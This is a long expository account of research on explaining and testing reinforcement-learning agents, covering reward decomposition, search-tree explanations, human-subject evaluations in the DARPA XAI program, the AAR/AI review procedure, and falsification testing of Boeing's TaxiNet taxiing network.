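Erwig and colleagues tested the method on an agent that collects fruit on a grid where lightning can strike. They used nine reward types, one for each fruit location and one for lightning. In one choice between moving right and moving up, three fruits gave moving right an advantage of 0.22, which outweighed its disadvantages of 0.20. In the vast majority of comparisons, a single reward type was enough to explain the preference.

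### When the parts describe different futures

The parts add up to a meaningful total only if they all describe the same future. During training, the agent adjusts each part after every move:

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl(r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\bigr)$$

This update moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. The next situation is $s'$, and $a'$ is the action assumed to follow. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three rules that differ only in how they pick $a'$.

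| Learning rule | Assumed next action | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | The best action for that reward type alone | The parts can describe incompatible futures |
| Decomposed SARSA | The action taken in training, including random experiments | The parts describe the agent as it behaved while learning |
| Decomposed Q-learning | The action with the highest total | The parts describe the finished agent |

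The HRA agent failed in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure. It stopped in the cell directly below a treasure chest and walked into the wall until the game ended. Its total Q-values did not explain why. The separate Q-values for each type of reward showed that it predicted extra gold for every action except the one that would take the treasure and end the game. The gold estimate assumed that the agent would collect the gold next, while the treasure estimate assumed that it would take the treasure next. The agent could not do both, but walking into the wall left it in the same cell, where it still predicted both rewards.

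Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that decomposed Q-learning converges to the correct value for every part. The proof covers agents that store their values in a table and try every action in every situation without limit, but not agents that use deep neural networks. Cliffworld was small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could compare the values that simple networks learned there with the correct ones. Decomposed Q-learning and SARSA came close to the correct values, but HRA did not.

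They also trained agents on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. The game also guides learning with *shaping rewards*, which, among other things, reward the lander for getting closer to the landing pad and penalize high speed. Near the pad, the speed and distance rewards dominated the minimal explanation, although the researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most. The same happened at other decision points. They concluded that shaping rewards governed the agents' choices almost entirely.

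This comes close to showing that the agent pursues a different objective from the intended one, but the bars don't quite establish it. A difference bar measures how much two actions differ on one type of reward. Firing an engine once may hardly change the chance of a crash, so the crash bar could be short even for an agent that would give up many other points to avoid crashing. A better test would compare actions at a moment when one of them leads straight to a crash.

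In Lunar Lander, the HRA agent also made a clear error, which a single total value would have hidden. It predicted large positive values for penalties, such as the one for high speed, that can only subtract points. The researchers traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. Adam had produced small positive values early on, and later updates amplified them.

### The 4-Towers experiment

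Anderson and colleagues tested reward decomposition on people who, unlike researchers examining their own agents, did not already know much about the agents. They used the tank game described earlier, which they called 4-Towers. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives a longer account of the experiment.

The team recruited 124 people at Oregon State University and excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Most of them, 97, had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers randomly assigned each two-hour session to one of four treatments:

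- *Control* participants saw the map, the tank's actions and the score.
- *Saliency* participants also saw maps of the objects that most affected the agent's predictions.
- *Rewards* participants saw, for each possible action, a bar for each of six reward types: damaging and destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.
- *Everything* participants saw both the saliency maps and the bars.

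To make the saliency maps, the researchers changed one property of one object at a time, such as its size or whether it was a friend or an enemy, and measured the change in each predicted reward, instead of blurring the screen as in the Atari work.

After a tutorial, each participant worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they saw the map, predicted which object the tank would attack, and gave a reason. Then they saw what the tank did, along with any explanation their treatment included. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

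Six of the researchers, including two who had designed the agent, wrote the first version of a scoring rubric for these descriptions. A description earned a quarter of the marks for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it maximizes its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. Subtler observations earned a little extra credit. The designers wanted the agent to follow these four ideas, so a high score mostly meant that a participant had worked out the specified objective, and discovering a departure from it would earn little.

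The Everything group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about once in 200 experiments if explanations made no difference). Neither kind of explanation alone produced a significant gain over the control. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, the bars helped (p = 0.0123). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual 0.05 cutoff (p = 0.0858).

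The written descriptions suggest that the two kinds of explanation helped people notice different things:

| Observation about the agent | Participants who made it | How many had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It maximizes its score | 46 | 36 saw reward bars |
| It takes future rewards into account | 13 | 9 saw reward bars |
| It expects penalties that it should not expect | 8 | 8 saw reward bars |
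| It behaves differently when close to death | 15 | 10 saw saliency maps |

The explanations did not reliably help people predict what the tank would do. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. When the tank attacked a fort that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than random guessing among the four targets. In one of those cases, everyone in the Rewards group was wrong. The saliency maps showed how strongly the tank's own health affected the decision, but the bars shown to that group did not.

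More information sometimes made predictions worse. On three of the 14 decisions, the Everything group was the least accurate and the control group the most accurate. On one of these, control participants could use a simple rule, that the tank attacks the enemy with the least health, which happened to be right. Some Everything participants tried to weigh all the maps and bars and got confused. The Everything group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. On every decision, showing the maps and bars together added more time than the sum of what each added separately.

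On several easy decisions, at least three-quarters of the control group predicted correctly without an explanation. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand and caution that their results may not apply to more complex games.

### An overstated penalty

Only eight people made the observation most relevant to finding an operative objective. The finished agent appeared never to fire on an ally when it had another target, yet its friendly-damage bars were strongly negative for many actions that attacked enemies. Anderson and colleagues called this "paranoia" and described it as a kind of bug in the agent's value estimates.

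They traced it to SARSA, the learning rule they had used. During training, the tank sometimes fired at random to try new actions, and some of those shots hit allies. SARSA includes the penalty for future random shots in the value of every action. The random shots stopped after training, but the learned values still included that penalty.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can get. Suppose one move in ten is random, every map holds one enemy and three allies, and hitting an ally costs 100 points. A random shot hits an ally three times out of four, so the average loss is 0.1 × 0.75 × 100 = 7.5 points per move. With a discount factor of 0.9, all future moves together count nine times as much as one immediate move (0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9). The friendly-damage bar for attacking an enemy would then be about −67, even though the finished tank would never choose to hit an ally on such maps.

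The overstated penalty may also have changed what the tank did, because each extra move adds expected penalties and makes a long life look worse than it is. The participant with the highest score wrote that the tank attacked the largest and healthiest base to take the most damage itself and spare its allies later. If so, the tank's objective in effect included dying sooner, which nobody had written into the reward. But the behavior also fits the designers' idea that large, healthy targets yield the most points. Retraining the tank with decomposed Q-learning, which leaves out the penalties from random shots, would help distinguish the two explanations.

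Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that reducing the random shots would not be a good fix. A useful explanation compares the chosen action with ones the agent would normally reject, and the agent has to try those actions to learn accurate values for them.

### Search trees

Reward bars show how much reward an agent predicts but not the events that would produce it. A large bar for destroyed enemies doesn't show which enemies would be destroyed or when. The 4-Towers agent was *model-free*, meaning it estimated values without predicting what would happen next. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues speculated that people struggled to form a coherent picture of this agent because it had no coherent model itself.

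The team therefore built a *model-based* agent, which plans ahead by predicting the results of its actions. It plays Tug of War, a two-player game made with the StarCraft II engine. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base in both. Every 30 seconds, players spend money on buildings that produce troops, which march down the lane and attack. A player wins by destroying either enemy base or by having the healthier bases after 40 rounds.

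*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent's three learned parts. One ranks possible actions, another predicts the next state of the game from both players' actions, and the third estimates the chance of winning from a given state. The agent combines them in a *search tree*, a branching diagram of possible futures, and assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the agent. If action X leads to a 90 or 40 percent chance of winning, depending on the reply, and action Y leads to 70 or 60 percent, the agent picks Y because 60 percent is the better worst case.

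At each decision, the agent considers 20 of its own actions and 10 replies to each, then five further actions and three replies to each from every resulting state. This produces a tree of 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 futures, each reaching one minute ahead. Because the agent chose its action by computing this tree, the tree necessarily shows how it chose, which a mimic might not. The tree is far too big for anyone to read whole, so the interface first shows only the line of play that the agent expects, and users open other branches as needed. Users can also see how the agent expects to win, such as an 88.8 percent chance of destroying the enemy's top base.

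Dodge and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent with 22 university students who had played strategy games but weren't experts in AI. Eleven saw explanations of the model-based agent. The other eleven used the same interface for a model-free agent, whose explanation amounted to a tree one step deep. The researchers counted *explanation-informed statements*, remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation.

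| Type of statement | Model-free group | Model-based group |
|---|---|---|
| Observations read off the explanation | 7 | 23 |
| Inferences about the agent | 9 | 16 |
| Bug reports, including confusion about the explanation | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

Ten of the 11 people in the model-based group made at least one such statement, compared with five of the 11 in the model-free group. The students clearly used the trees, but the count doesn't show that they understood the agent better, because a tree contains more to comment on than a single step and a confused remark counted as a bug report. The study was small and qualitative, and Dodge and colleagues took the result as encouragement to keep working with model-based agents. They later added a structured review procedure, After-Action Review for AI.

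Developers got more definite results from the trees. Lam and colleagues had five people who had built the system or the agent spend about four hours looking for flaws in games the agent lost. They concentrated on moments just before the agent's estimated chance of winning dropped sharply. They found predictions that broke the rules of the game:

- The agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which never happens in Tug of War.
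- It predicted enemy troops of a type that the enemy had no building to produce.
- It predicted that its own base would be destroyed, then carried on into a further round that could not take place and gave itself some chance of winning there.

The team wrote an automatic check for the base-health error and ran it on six lost games. In four, the agent had predicted rising base health at the decision before its defeat. *Beyond Value* (2022) builds on this with a tool for writing such checks. In one game with 29 decision points and 103,520 predicted transitions, a single check found 663 flawed states, 611 of them at the last decision before the agent lost.

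These checks work because the agent plans with quantities that people recognize, such as base health and numbers of troops. Lam and colleagues warn that agents which plan with learned internal codes will be much harder to inspect. Even in Tug of War, the tree shows which futures the agent rated highly but not why, because a neural network turns the predicted states at the ends of the tree's branches into chances of winning.

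### Goals in words and dialogue

PARC and UCLA set out to communicate goals more directly. PARC's COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation) controlled a simulated drone. As Gunning and Aha describe it, users and the system would first establish shared meanings for the words in its explanations. COGLE's cognitive model, which represents knowledge roughly as psychologists think people do, organized the drone's task knowledge in levels, with actions that have long-range effects above those with local ones. One interface would split the flight path on a map into segments and explain each. Another would let users examine the drone's competence and predict how it would perform on a mission.

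The upper levels of such a model are a natural place to look for a goal, since they hold the actions with the widest effects. But COGLE builds its readable policies to match those the drone's neural networks learned, and if the match is imperfect, the stated goal may belong only to the readable version. Gunning and Aha wrote midway through the program, when tests of COGLE with drone operators and analysts were still planned, so their account doesn't show whether the drone's stated goals matched its behavior.

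UCLA planned a system that would give three levels of explanation: how it combined evidence into a conclusion, what would have happened had it acted differently, and its reasons for its decisions, called utility explanations. The system would explain itself in a dialogue while modeling the user's beliefs, including what the user thought the system was doing. Gunning and Aha say little about how the system would calculate a utility explanation.

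*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a scouting game in which robots and a user communicate about values through dialogue. The robot scouts must plan for a user whose priorities they don't know. They propose a plan and explain it in a way that reveals their current estimate of the user's values. The user responds, and the scouts revise the estimate and plan again. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) summarizes related work by Yuan and colleagues, who measured how well people estimated a robot's values and how close the robot's values came to the true ones. They found evidence that the people and the robot learned from each other.

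The scouts' explanations can reveal their values because the programmers gave the scouts an explicit estimate, which they use to plan and can report. The 4-Towers tank has no comparable record of its goal, only the reward types its designers wrote.

### Who chooses the reward types

In reward decomposition, the designer of the explanation splits the reward into types before the agent starts to learn (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The explanation therefore cannot include a bar for any type the designer left out.

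The tank that prefers large targets illustrates this. If it had learned with the six reward types of 4-Towers, the bars for enemy damage would be tall whenever it fired on the largest object. They would be right on its training maps, where that object was always an enemy fort. On a map with a large allied fort, the tank's networks might still predict enemy damage for firing on it. A careful user would then see a tall enemy-damage bar beside an ally and realize that something was wrong. But this clue would appear only on a map where the largest object was not an enemy, and none of the bars would show that the tank was choosing targets by size.

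Adding the 4-Towers saliency maps would help, since one of them tested each object's size. But the designers had thought to include size, and it made sense for the tank to respond to it, because large forts have more health to lose and so offer more points.

Some researchers have tried to find the reward types automatically, without a list from the designers. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) splits a reward into parts such that an agent pursuing one part does not collect another. Because the method starts from the reward the designers supplied, it can reveal structure in that reward that they had not labeled, but it won't reveal a preference that the agent acquired from the training maps and that is not part of the reward.

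Milani and colleagues also argue that reward-based explanations need a further step before anyone can act on them, because a user who notices that a bar is wrong doesn't learn which experiences made it wrong. They suggest combining the bars with methods that identify the training experiences behind each estimate. For the tank, these methods might lead an engineer to maps on which every large object was an enemy.

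Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) find in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that existing methods mostly explain what an agent perceives and what causes its actions, leaving goals as a gap across the field. A proposed framework they cite would also explain an agent's goals, expectations and dispositions. Reward bars and search trees explain more about goals than most methods do, but reward bars start from a written reward and search trees from a known way to win, so neither recovers an unknown reward from behavior alone.

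## Testing explanations on people

The reward bars in the 4-Towers study came directly from the numbers that the tank used, but they did not always help people predict its moves. A correct explanation can fail to help anyone, so DARPA judged explanations by their effect on users. Gunning and Aha write that an automatic score for explainability would be convenient, but that measuring how well an explanation works requires psychological experiments.

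The psychology team argued in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) that whether a statement counts as an explanation depends on what the listener needs, already knows and is trying to do. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. The team listed ten questions that lead people to want an explanation, such as "How does it work?" and "What will it do next?" As with Gunning's six questions, none concerns what the system is trying to achieve. The closest, "What does it achieve?", is about the system's functions and uses.

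### The five measures

DARPA's framework included measures of the learned model, mainly its accuracy compared with that of the best systems that offer no explanations. Five more measures covered the explanations.

| Measure | Who supplies the evidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Researchers who did not build the system | Answers to a yes-or-no checklist |
| Satisfaction | Users, after working with the system | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
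| Mental model | Users | Their descriptions and predictions of the system |
| Task performance | Users and system together | Success at the job |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Users | Whether they follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong |

Researchers can judge *explanation goodness* without any users. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), the psychology team wrote that the judges in a proper experiment would not be the system's creators. The team's 2023 checklist has seven statements, such as that the explanation is detailed enough and that it shows how reliable the software is, but none concerns whether the explanation correctly describes how the system works. Team member Robert Hoffman (2019) had put this property, "veridicality or fidelity", first in a list of criteria from the research literature. An explanation from a mimic model that wrongly gives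 the tank's rule as "fire on the enemy fort" could therefore satisfy the whole checklist.

Users rate their *satisfaction* on seven statements that are almost the same as those on the checklist, but they answer after using the system. The team warns that people may feel satisfied even if their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

A *mental model* is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. The team's literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), found that few earlier studies had examined mental models directly, and that some had used a questionnaire about workload instead. The team later listed eleven methods for finding out what a user understands. For example, a user can describe the system, predict what it will do, draw a diagram of how it works, teach it back to the researcher, or look for planted mistakes in an explanation.

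These methods can give different results. In one earlier study, the quality of people's diagrams did not match their success at prediction. In another, people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even wrong understanding of it. The team therefore recommends using more than one method, and suggests a representative group of 10 to 12 participants can be enough for this part of a study.

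Researchers can score a user's description by breaking an expert's account into separate propositions and counting how many the user also gave. The team's example, an explanation of a car's cruise control, has six propositions, including that a magnet sits on the drive shaft and that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A user who gives three of them has a model that is half complete by this count. Because the expert's account is the standard, a user who notices something the expert missed earns little or nothing for it, as with the 4-Towers rubric.

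*Task performance* is how well the user and the system do the job together. Gunning and Aha report that explanations substantially improved task performance in early studies by SRI, whose system answers questions about images and video, but they give no figures.

*Appropriate trust* is hard to capture in a questionnaire. The psychology team's trust scale has eight statements, including that the tool's outputs are predictable and that the user feels safe relying on it. Agreement with these statements shows how much people trust a tool, but whether that trust is appropriate depends on when the tool is right. In a hypothetical example, an analyst reviews 100 recommendations, 80 of which are correct. The analyst makes the right decision when they accept a correct recommendation or reject a wrong one.

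| | Correct ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Persuasive explanation | 78 | 18 | 80 |
| Informative explanation | 78 | 4 | 94 |

With the persuasive explanation, the analyst accepts 96 recommendations instead of 80 but makes no more correct decisions than before. With the informative one, the analyst accepts 82 and makes 14 more correct decisions. The persuasive explanation would probably score higher on a trust questionnaire.

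The team also argues that people hold a mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust, and may rely on a system for one task while doubting it for another. It rejects the common view that trust is a single quantity that settles at the correct level. A single rating per user doesn't capture these differences.

### Four experimental conditions

A gain in task performance could come from the explanations or from a better underlying model. To separate these, Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for the experiments:

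- *Without explanation*: participants use the explainable system with its explanations turned off.
- *With explanation*: the system explains every recommendation, decision and action.
- *Partial explanation*: the system gives only some of its explanations, or parts of them.
- *Control*: participants use a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

Testing the same model with and without explanations isolates their effect. This control is necessary because an explainable model might be less accurate than an ordinary one, and users might then do better with the ordinary one even if explanations help them. Showing people only part of an explanation helps identify which parts matter. For example, the 4-Towers study gave some people only saliency maps and others only reward bars.

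No condition includes a convincing but wrong explanation. Adding such a condition would show whether people benefit from the information in an explanation or only feel reassured by having one. The Space Invaders study of flawed agents came close, because its comparison group saw weaker explanations and did no better with them than with video alone.

### The psychology team's model of explanation

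In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists the psychology team's members as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and himself. DARPA had asked them for a computational model that would have let developers estimate how well an explanation would serve its users before recruiting any. It also wanted them to check the model against the developers' results.

The team first developed a descriptive model that shows where each measure belongs. Instruction gives users an initial mental model of the system. The system then makes a decision and explains it, and researchers can test the explanation for goodness and satisfaction. The explanation revises the users' mental model, which researchers test for accuracy. A better mental model improves performance, and users' initial trust or mistrust gives way to appropriate trust, so they use the system where they should.

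Each link in this chain is a hypothesis. The team expected, for instance, that users who could explore how, when and why a system fails would rely on it appropriately. The 4-Towers results do not fully fit the chain, because people who described the tank better were not reliably better at predicting its behavior.

The team later called its own model psychologically deficient. People seldom learn about a complex system in fixed stages. They notice a gap in their understanding, make up a story about how the system works, judge whether it is plausible, and may go back for more information. Some are never curious enough to start. Explanations can also suppress curiosity, for example by giving people too much detail or no way to ask questions.

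In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) studied how people explain things in natural settings, especially complex systems and technologies. They developed one model of local explaining (why a device did something surprising) and another of global explaining (how the device works). They also found that several beliefs about how explaining happens are mistaken.

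The team worked on a computational model, which Mueller (2020) described in *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. It joins two lines of research from mathematical psychology, one on how people learn categories from feedback and one on how to represent what a learner knows. But DARPA's managers concluded that the computational part of the assignment was too ambitious, and the program used the team's descriptive models to design its evaluations.

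The team's other findings suggest why this part was so hard. Software that predicted the effect of an explanation would need to represent what a particular user knows, wants and wrongly believes. Its developers would also need results from comparable experiments to check its predictions, and the XAI program did not produce such results.

### Three evaluations without a common test

The XAI program held three major evaluations, one in its first phase and two in its second. Its researchers ran user studies with about 12,700 participants. About 1,900 took part under supervision, in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 or so took part on their own, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A local ethics board reviewed the plan for every study, and a Defense Department office then reviewed the plan and the board's findings.

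DARPA soon gave up its plan for common test problems after deciding that it would learn more from varied approaches in many settings. That was reasonable at the time, because nobody knew which kinds of explanation would work and the teams' systems had little in common.

Nobody could compare the methods directly because the teams tested them on different tasks. Oregon State tested counterfactual states on a Space Invaders agent and Charles River tested causal explanations in StarCraft II, so the results do not show which method would have worked better on either task. For the same reason, the 12,700 participants cannot be treated as the sample for one large experiment.

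Without a common test, the evaluators judged the quality of the studies. In the final year, a group led by Eric Vorm at the Naval Research Laboratory developed the *Explanation Scoring System*, which rates the design of a user study numerically. The evaluators rated whether each study's task, domain, explanations, explanation interface, choice of users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis were appropriate and robust.

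A high score therefore meant that a study's results could be trusted, even if they showed that the explanation had failed. The hint-pixel survey would probably have lost points because all 31 students saw the plain video first. The 4-Towers study, which used random assignment and included a group that saw no explanations, would probably have scored higher. DARPA does not appear to have published scores for individual teams, so outsiders cannot use them to tell the program's stronger findings from its weaker ones.

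### After-Action Review for AI

Oregon State's team came to think that people needed a procedure as well as an explanation. Dodge and colleagues realized that the students in their Tug of War study had to work out how to study the agent while also working out how it reasoned. The researchers adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the mid-1970s and used mainly to give soldiers feedback after training, and called their version *After-Action Review for AI* (AAR/AI).

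The Army reviews an exercise as a team. In AAR/AI, a facilitator guides a person, the assessor, who is deciding whether and when to rely on an agent. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, set out seven steps:

1. The facilitator defines the rules of the review and describes the situation.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The assessor is about to watch some of the agent's play, and first describes what should happen.
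4. The assessor watches and describes what did happen.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened, then sees the agent's own explanation.
6. The assessor decides what to learn from this decision, including whether to let the agent make such decisions and what to change.
7. After the last decision, the assessor draws lessons from the whole review.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision under review. The researchers asked for a prediction first so that assessors would think about the right move instead of passively going along with the agent.

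In an early trial, 11 people wrote their answers on index cards and looked at explanations that the researchers had drawn in advance. The questions led people to think about the agent in different ways. When the researchers asked what should happen next, most remarks were about what the agent could do. When they asked what to change, roughly half were about how to get a different result. The trial had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the procedure made people better at judging the agent.

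In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) ran that comparison with 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. They flipped a coin to assign each person to work with AAR/AI (33 people) or without it (32), and held the sessions over Zoom because of the pandemic.

All participants watched the same game of Tug of War, and the researchers told them beforehand that the agent would lose. They had 10 to 40 minutes at each of two decision points to find problems in the agent's reasoning. Both groups saw the same part of its search tree, which covered five of the 20 actions it had considered. The AAR/AI group answered questions about what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. They had to finish one branch before starting another, and could label the problems they found. The other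 group answered only a question about what the agent had done, and could search the tree in any order.

The tree contained ten flaws, five at each decision point. Half were errors in predicting the next state of the game. In one, the agent expected two enemy units called immortals, although the enemy had a single building that could make only one per round. The other half were errors in estimating who would win. In one of these, the agent gave itself a better than 99 percent chance of winning after buying one marine and a 0.1 percent chance after buying two.

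Khanna and colleagues scored people on recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of the ten flaws that a person found, with partial credit for finding the right place or giving an incomplete description. *Precision* is the share of a person's reports that matched a real flaw.

| Average per person | With AAR/AI (33 people) | Without AAR/AI (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
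| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

People who used AAR/AI submitted about twice as many reports and found almost three times as many flaws. Their precision, the share of reports that were correct, was also higher, so they had not simply flagged everything. All three differences were statistically significant, though the difference in precision only barely was (p = 0.046). Khanna and colleagues also write that these people were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of probabilities. Recall, the share of flaws found, is a better guide to the size of the effect.

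Even with AAR/AI, the average person earned credit for fewer than a quarter of the flaws, and more than four out of five reports did not match any flaw. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour sessions were too short. The flaws were easier to see than they would have been in practice. All ten had occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some of them because people in trial runs rarely noticed the subtle ones. They also made sure that the visible part of the tree contained all ten.

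The AAR/AI group spent significantly more time on the task, which may explain some of its advantage. People who labeled problems with ideas from the game, arithmetic or AI, such as "battlefield counting issues", tended to score higher, so the labels may have helped too. But this is only a correlation, and people who understood the agent better may have written better labels.

In Step 2, the facilitator tells the assessor the agent's objective. This suits the Army, which reviews soldiers against training objectives and a commander's intent, but it limits what the procedure can uncover about a learned agent, whose actual objective may differ from the one its designers would give the facilitator. An assessor who has been told that the agent is trying to win will probably see a strange move as a poor attempt at winning.

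The ten flaws did not test whether people could detect that an agent had the wrong goal. The researchers had looked for predictions that were objectively wrong, such as those that broke the rules of the game, and a player who knows the rules can recognize these. An agent can have the wrong goal without making such predictions. The tank that prefers large targets could correctly predict the result of every shot and still fire on an allied fort.

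Step 3 gives assessors some chance of noticing such a preference. An assessor who writes down that the tank should attack a small enemy fort, and then sees it attack a large ally, has a reason to doubt the stated objective. A facilitator could go further by leaving out step 2 and asking assessors to infer the objective from the agent's decisions. Khanna and colleagues did not test this variation.

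### Trust without better judgment

People in the AAR/AI study looked for mistakes because the researchers asked them to. Most users aren't asked to, and an explanation can then make a wrong answer more convincing. In a question-answering experiment, researchers collected 156 explanations written or marked up by people and compared them with explanations from standard XAI methods and ChatGPT. The 136 participants found the saliency maps made by people more helpful than those made by machines. However, the more participants trusted the AI and its explanations, the worse they tended to do at the task.

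The researchers concluded that helpful explanations can lower performance when they support a wrong prediction. The correlation is what one would expect if the explanations worked like the persuasive one in the analyst example, but it does not prove the conclusion, because people who found the task difficult may have been more willing to trust the AI.

In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), the psychology team wrote that explanations should raise trust only where trust is justified. Not all of the program's results meet that standard. The Berkeley team found that users trusted a system more if it could take their advice, beyond the effect of explanations, but greater trust alone does not show that they relied on it more wisely. Charles River's StarCraft II study is better evidence because players learned when not to use a flawed helper, although the researchers had planted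 the flaw.

Many other XAI studies don't involve people. Researchers instead calculate properties of an explanation, such as its complexity or consistency, but they define and measure these in different ways, so the results are hard to compare. A user study would at least show whether anyone understood the explanation. The DARPA program compares well with the rest of the field in testing explanations on people.

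Researchers who test explanations without participants can reply that people are poor judges of whether an explanation is true. A computation can show whether a saliency map changes when the network's weights are randomized, but a participant who sees only the map cannot tell and might rate a meaningless one highly. That is a good reason to run such checks, but passing them does not make an explanation useful. In the hint-pixel experiment, the researchers could confirm that the maps highlighted the planted pixels before they surveyed any students. Of the 31 students shown the maps, 13 still did not pick the right agent.

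## Proving and testing safety before deployment

Explainable AI depended on people to judge its explanations, while the Assured Autonomy teams checked vehicles against written specifications, which a computer can do. Engineers wrote the specification, modeled the conditions the vehicle would meet, and searched for failures. They then used what they learned to retrain the network and tried to prove limits on its behavior. One case study, of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, covers every step except the proof.

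### The 1.5-meter rule

Boeing built an experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, for the program. A forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing supplies images to a neural network. For each image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the runway's centerline, called the *cross-track error*, and the angle between the aircraft and that line. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering command. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a University of California, Berkeley, toolkit for analyzing AI-based systems in simulation.

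Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. The researchers wrote this in a logic for statements about time:

$$\varphi_{\text{always}}=\Box\,(\text{CTE}\le 1.5)$$

CTE is the size of the cross-track error, and □ means "at every moment from now on". In many tests the aircraft started up to 8 meters from the line and would have broken this rule at once, so the researchers also used a weaker version:

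$$\varphi_{\text{eventually}}=\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,(\text{CTE}\le 1.5)$$

The new symbol means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds". The aircraft must come within 1.5 meters of the line within those 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second simulation ends.

A pass or fail result gives a search little information about which conditions to try next. VerifAI also calculates a score called *robustness*, which is positive when a run meets the specification and negative when it doesn't. For the "always" version, the score is 1.5 minus the largest cross-track error in meters, so an aircraft that strays 1.2 meters scores 0.3 and one that strays 4 meters scores −2.5. The search can then move toward conditions with lower scores before any run has failed.

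### Searching for failures

VerifAI varies conditions that could occur on a runway, rather than making the slight pixel changes that can often fool an image network but may never occur there. Fremont and colleagues described these conditions in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes with randomly chosen features. Their program varied the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its direction, the type of cloud, the amount of rain, and the time of day. It set each run between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., made two-thirds of the runs dry, and allowed rain only with clouds that could produce it. The aircraft could start up to 2,000 meters down the runway and point up to 30 degrees away from the centerline.

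VerifAI chose values for the six variables, and the flight simulator X-Plane drew the camera images and moved the aircraft. An automated search of this kind for ways to break a specification is called *falsification*. Boeing had not told the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they couldn't aim at known gaps. They found failures easily anyway. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the weaker specification only 55.2 percent of the time, and in 9.1 percent of runs it left the runway. (These figures come from a copy that the researchers trained after Boeing shared its settings. Boeing's own version behaved much the same.)

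The researchers then plotted the scores against each variable. TaxiNet did badly in dim early-morning light. It also failed around 1,450 meters down the runway, where a second runway crosses the first and interrupts its markings. There the median score dropped to about −30, which means the aircraft had veered completely off the runway.

The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 a.m. the aircraft did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did worse under the clear sky. Brightness could not be the cause, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. Comparing images, the researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. They reran the cloudless scenario at different times of day with X-Plane's shadows on and off. Without shadows, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared.

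The researchers changed only the suspected cause and watched the behavior, which is the kind of experiment Atrey and colleagues wanted from people who interpret saliency maps. The researchers also tested which part of TaxiNet was responsible by giving the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the specification in every run that had failed, so the network's estimates had caused all the failures.

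### What retraining fixed

Fremont and colleagues trained three new networks, using as many images as Boeing had used for the original. For the first, they drew random images from their Scenic program. For the second, they spread the images more evenly over the possible conditions. For the third, they took half the training images from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 meters, which includes the intersection, and extra images from the start of the runway.

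| Network | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random images | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread images | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the trouble spots | 86% | 0.5% |

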